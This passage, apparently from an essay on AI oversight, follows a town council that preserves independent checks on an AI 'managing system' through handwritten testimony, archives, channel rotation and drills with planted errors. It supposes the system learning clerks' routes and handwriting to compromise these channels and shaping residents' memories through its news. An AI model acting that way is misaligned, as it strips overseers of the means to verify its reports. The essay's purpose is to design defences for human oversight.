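Clerks who collect testimony by hand are partly protected from this because they use the skill that the council wants to preserve every day. The councillors, who read the app's summaries for eleven months of the year, are more exposed. When the clerks bring in 300 handwritten interviews in the twelfth month, the councillors may find them untidy and slow to read, and ask for a summary.

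### When nobody remembers anything else

Even with good clerks and intact paper, the town will eventually have no one left who knew life before the managing system. A resident who was 20 when the system took over will be 50 after thirty years and 80 after sixty. Newcomers can bring an outside view, but only as long as they come from places that aren't run by the same system or one like it.

The influence on older residents starts much earlier. Ruth may remember the old clinic, but after years of news from the system she may remember it as worse than it was. Uninfluenced testimony becomes scarcer gradually, and sooner on some subjects than on others.

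Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill to do it alone. A resident born after the takeover is in a similar position when the clerk asks whether the clinic is good, because she has never known another one. She can still report that she waited nine weeks and was in pain, and the council should take that as seriously as Ruth's account. But she may not know that people once expected to wait less.

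Testimony from before the change can supply part of what she lacks. Suppose the council interviewed 500 residents in the last year before the takeover, wrote the answers on paper and read the answers' fingerprint aloud in public. The interviews would record what residents considered a long wait at the time and what they complained about unprompted. If the managing system later reports that residents always waited nine weeks, the council can check that against the interviews.

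Earlier answers are most useful if the council plans the comparison in advance. It could read everyone the same short story about a woman who waits five weeks for a doctor and ask whether the wait is acceptable. If 30 percent accept it before the takeover and 70 percent accept it ten years later, people's standards have shifted. A rise in the share who call their own lives good would then be weaker evidence that their lives have improved. Collecting the earlier answers is the only job the council can't postpone, because it can't get them after the takeover.

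The comparison doesn't show why standards shifted. The system's news may have persuaded people to accept long waits, or people may have learned that urgent cases now go first and that waiting does the others no harm. The archive can't settle this, because nobody can ask the 500 residents in it a follow-up question or tell them about the new arrangements. Their interviews also predate the system, so if it causes a kind of loneliness that didn't exist before, none of them will have described it.

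An archive also needs people who can read it. If the handwriting becomes too hard for young residents to read and the managing system reads it to them, they will learn about the past through the system that the archive was meant to check. The council could ask older residents to read the statements aloud to younger ones while the older residents are still able to. The older residents could also explain what a "surgery hour" was and disagree about whether it worked.

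### Renewing a channel before it fails

The council could replace its channel every year instead of keeping one indefinitely, but how much this helps depends on why the hazard grows.

Suppose the monthly hazard of compromise starts at 0.001 and doubles every five months because the system is learning the clerks' routes, their handwriting and the weak hinge on the cupboard. If the council replaces the channel every year, using new people and a different building, the hazard returns to 0.001 each time. The chance of compromise is then about 3 percent a year, and the council has an even chance of going 22 years without one, compared with 33 months if it keeps a single channel.

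If the hazard grows because the system is becoming more capable at everything, replacing the channel doesn't reset it. If the council opened another channel of the same kind after three years, the hazard would start at about 0.15 a month and median survival would be less than four months. New passwords and a new computer wouldn't help much at that point, so the council would have to switch to a method with a different physical limit, such as handwriting.

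Replacing a channel also ends compromises that nobody has noticed, which helps even if the hazard is constant. With a constant hazard of 0.01 per month, a channel that has run for ten years has only a 30 percent chance of still being intact. If the council switches to a clean channel every year, the chance never falls below about 89 percent.

Changing the survey method makes results harder to compare from year to year. If the favourable share rises from 60 to 66 percent in the year that the council switches from letters to interviews, the switch may be the reason. The council can use both methods in one round to measure the effect of the switch, but with 300 residents in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 8 percentage points. It would do better to choose by lot each year from two or three methods that it knows well, shortly before the survey, so that the system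 has little time to prepare.

Rotating staff involves a similar compromise. A clerk who has served for twenty years knows the residents, but the system has had twenty years to learn what she overlooks and whom she trusts. If all five clerks leave together, their successors have to learn the job from a manual, which the system may have written. If one leaves each year, every new clerk works beside four people who already know the job.

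Regular drills keep the method usable. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, modelled how skill changes as people delegate more work to AI. Writing H for skill, from 0 to 1, and q for the share of work that people delegate, their equation is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + 0.01)(1 - H)(1 - q) - \beta H q$$

where α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. People learn only from the work they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill to build on. Once H is close to zero, recovery is therefore very slow, even if they stop delegating altogether. In the simulations, making people do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserved 92 percent more skill than the baseline. Periodic AI failures also helped, because they forced people to practise.

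These results come from a model that is only loosely tied to real data. Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate for endoscopy to match the Polish study's drop of about a fifth, so the match is not evidence for the model. The Norwegian trial suggests that this rate may be too high. Park and colleagues also treated pilots' 38 percent failure rate on a simulator task as a 38 percent loss of skill. Twenty percent is therefore a reasonable starting point for a council, but not a known safe level. Older research on forgetting also found a large loss after a year without practice, so clerks who collect testimony by hand only once a year may be relearning the job every time.

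A drill should cover the whole channel. Four times a year, ten clerks could each interview four residents in a day, carry the sheets to the town hall, read them in pairs and announce the totals aloud. If they practise only the interviews, the council might not discover problems with the later steps, such as a missing key to the cupboard, until an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. Someone could add five altered statements to the pile and keep a list of them on paper. If the readers find only one, the council should retrain them before it relies on their next report.

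### The pull of convenience

These precautions are not very expensive. At four interviews a day, a check sample of 300 residents takes 75 working days a year, and the four drills take another 40. Together that is about half of one full-time job. Listing streets, reading and training might bring the total to one or two salaries for a town of 10,000. But the app can survey every resident overnight for almost nothing, so the clerks will always look expensive by comparison.

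In a study of people who work with AI, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), one participant answered concerns about lost skills with "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Another asked what would happen when the AI failed and they had forgotten how to think. Both have a point, but workers notice the extra speed every day and may never experience the failure. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, since early evidence suggests that people like AI systems less when the design makes them rely on the AI less.

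The longer the clerks' results match the app's, the harder it is to justify keeping the clerks. After six years of matching results, a councillor could reasonably ask what the town has gained from its 1,800 interviews. The checks may have kept the managing system honest, or it may have been honest all along, and the results would match in either case. If the council won't value the clerks until they find a mismatch, it may dismiss them before they find one.

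The council can help the channel last longer by voting on its funding less often. If each vote has a 10 percent chance of ending the funding, yearly votes give the channel a median life of less than seven years. Funding the clerks for five years at a time raises the median to about 33 years, provided the larger sum doesn't make councillors more likely to refuse.
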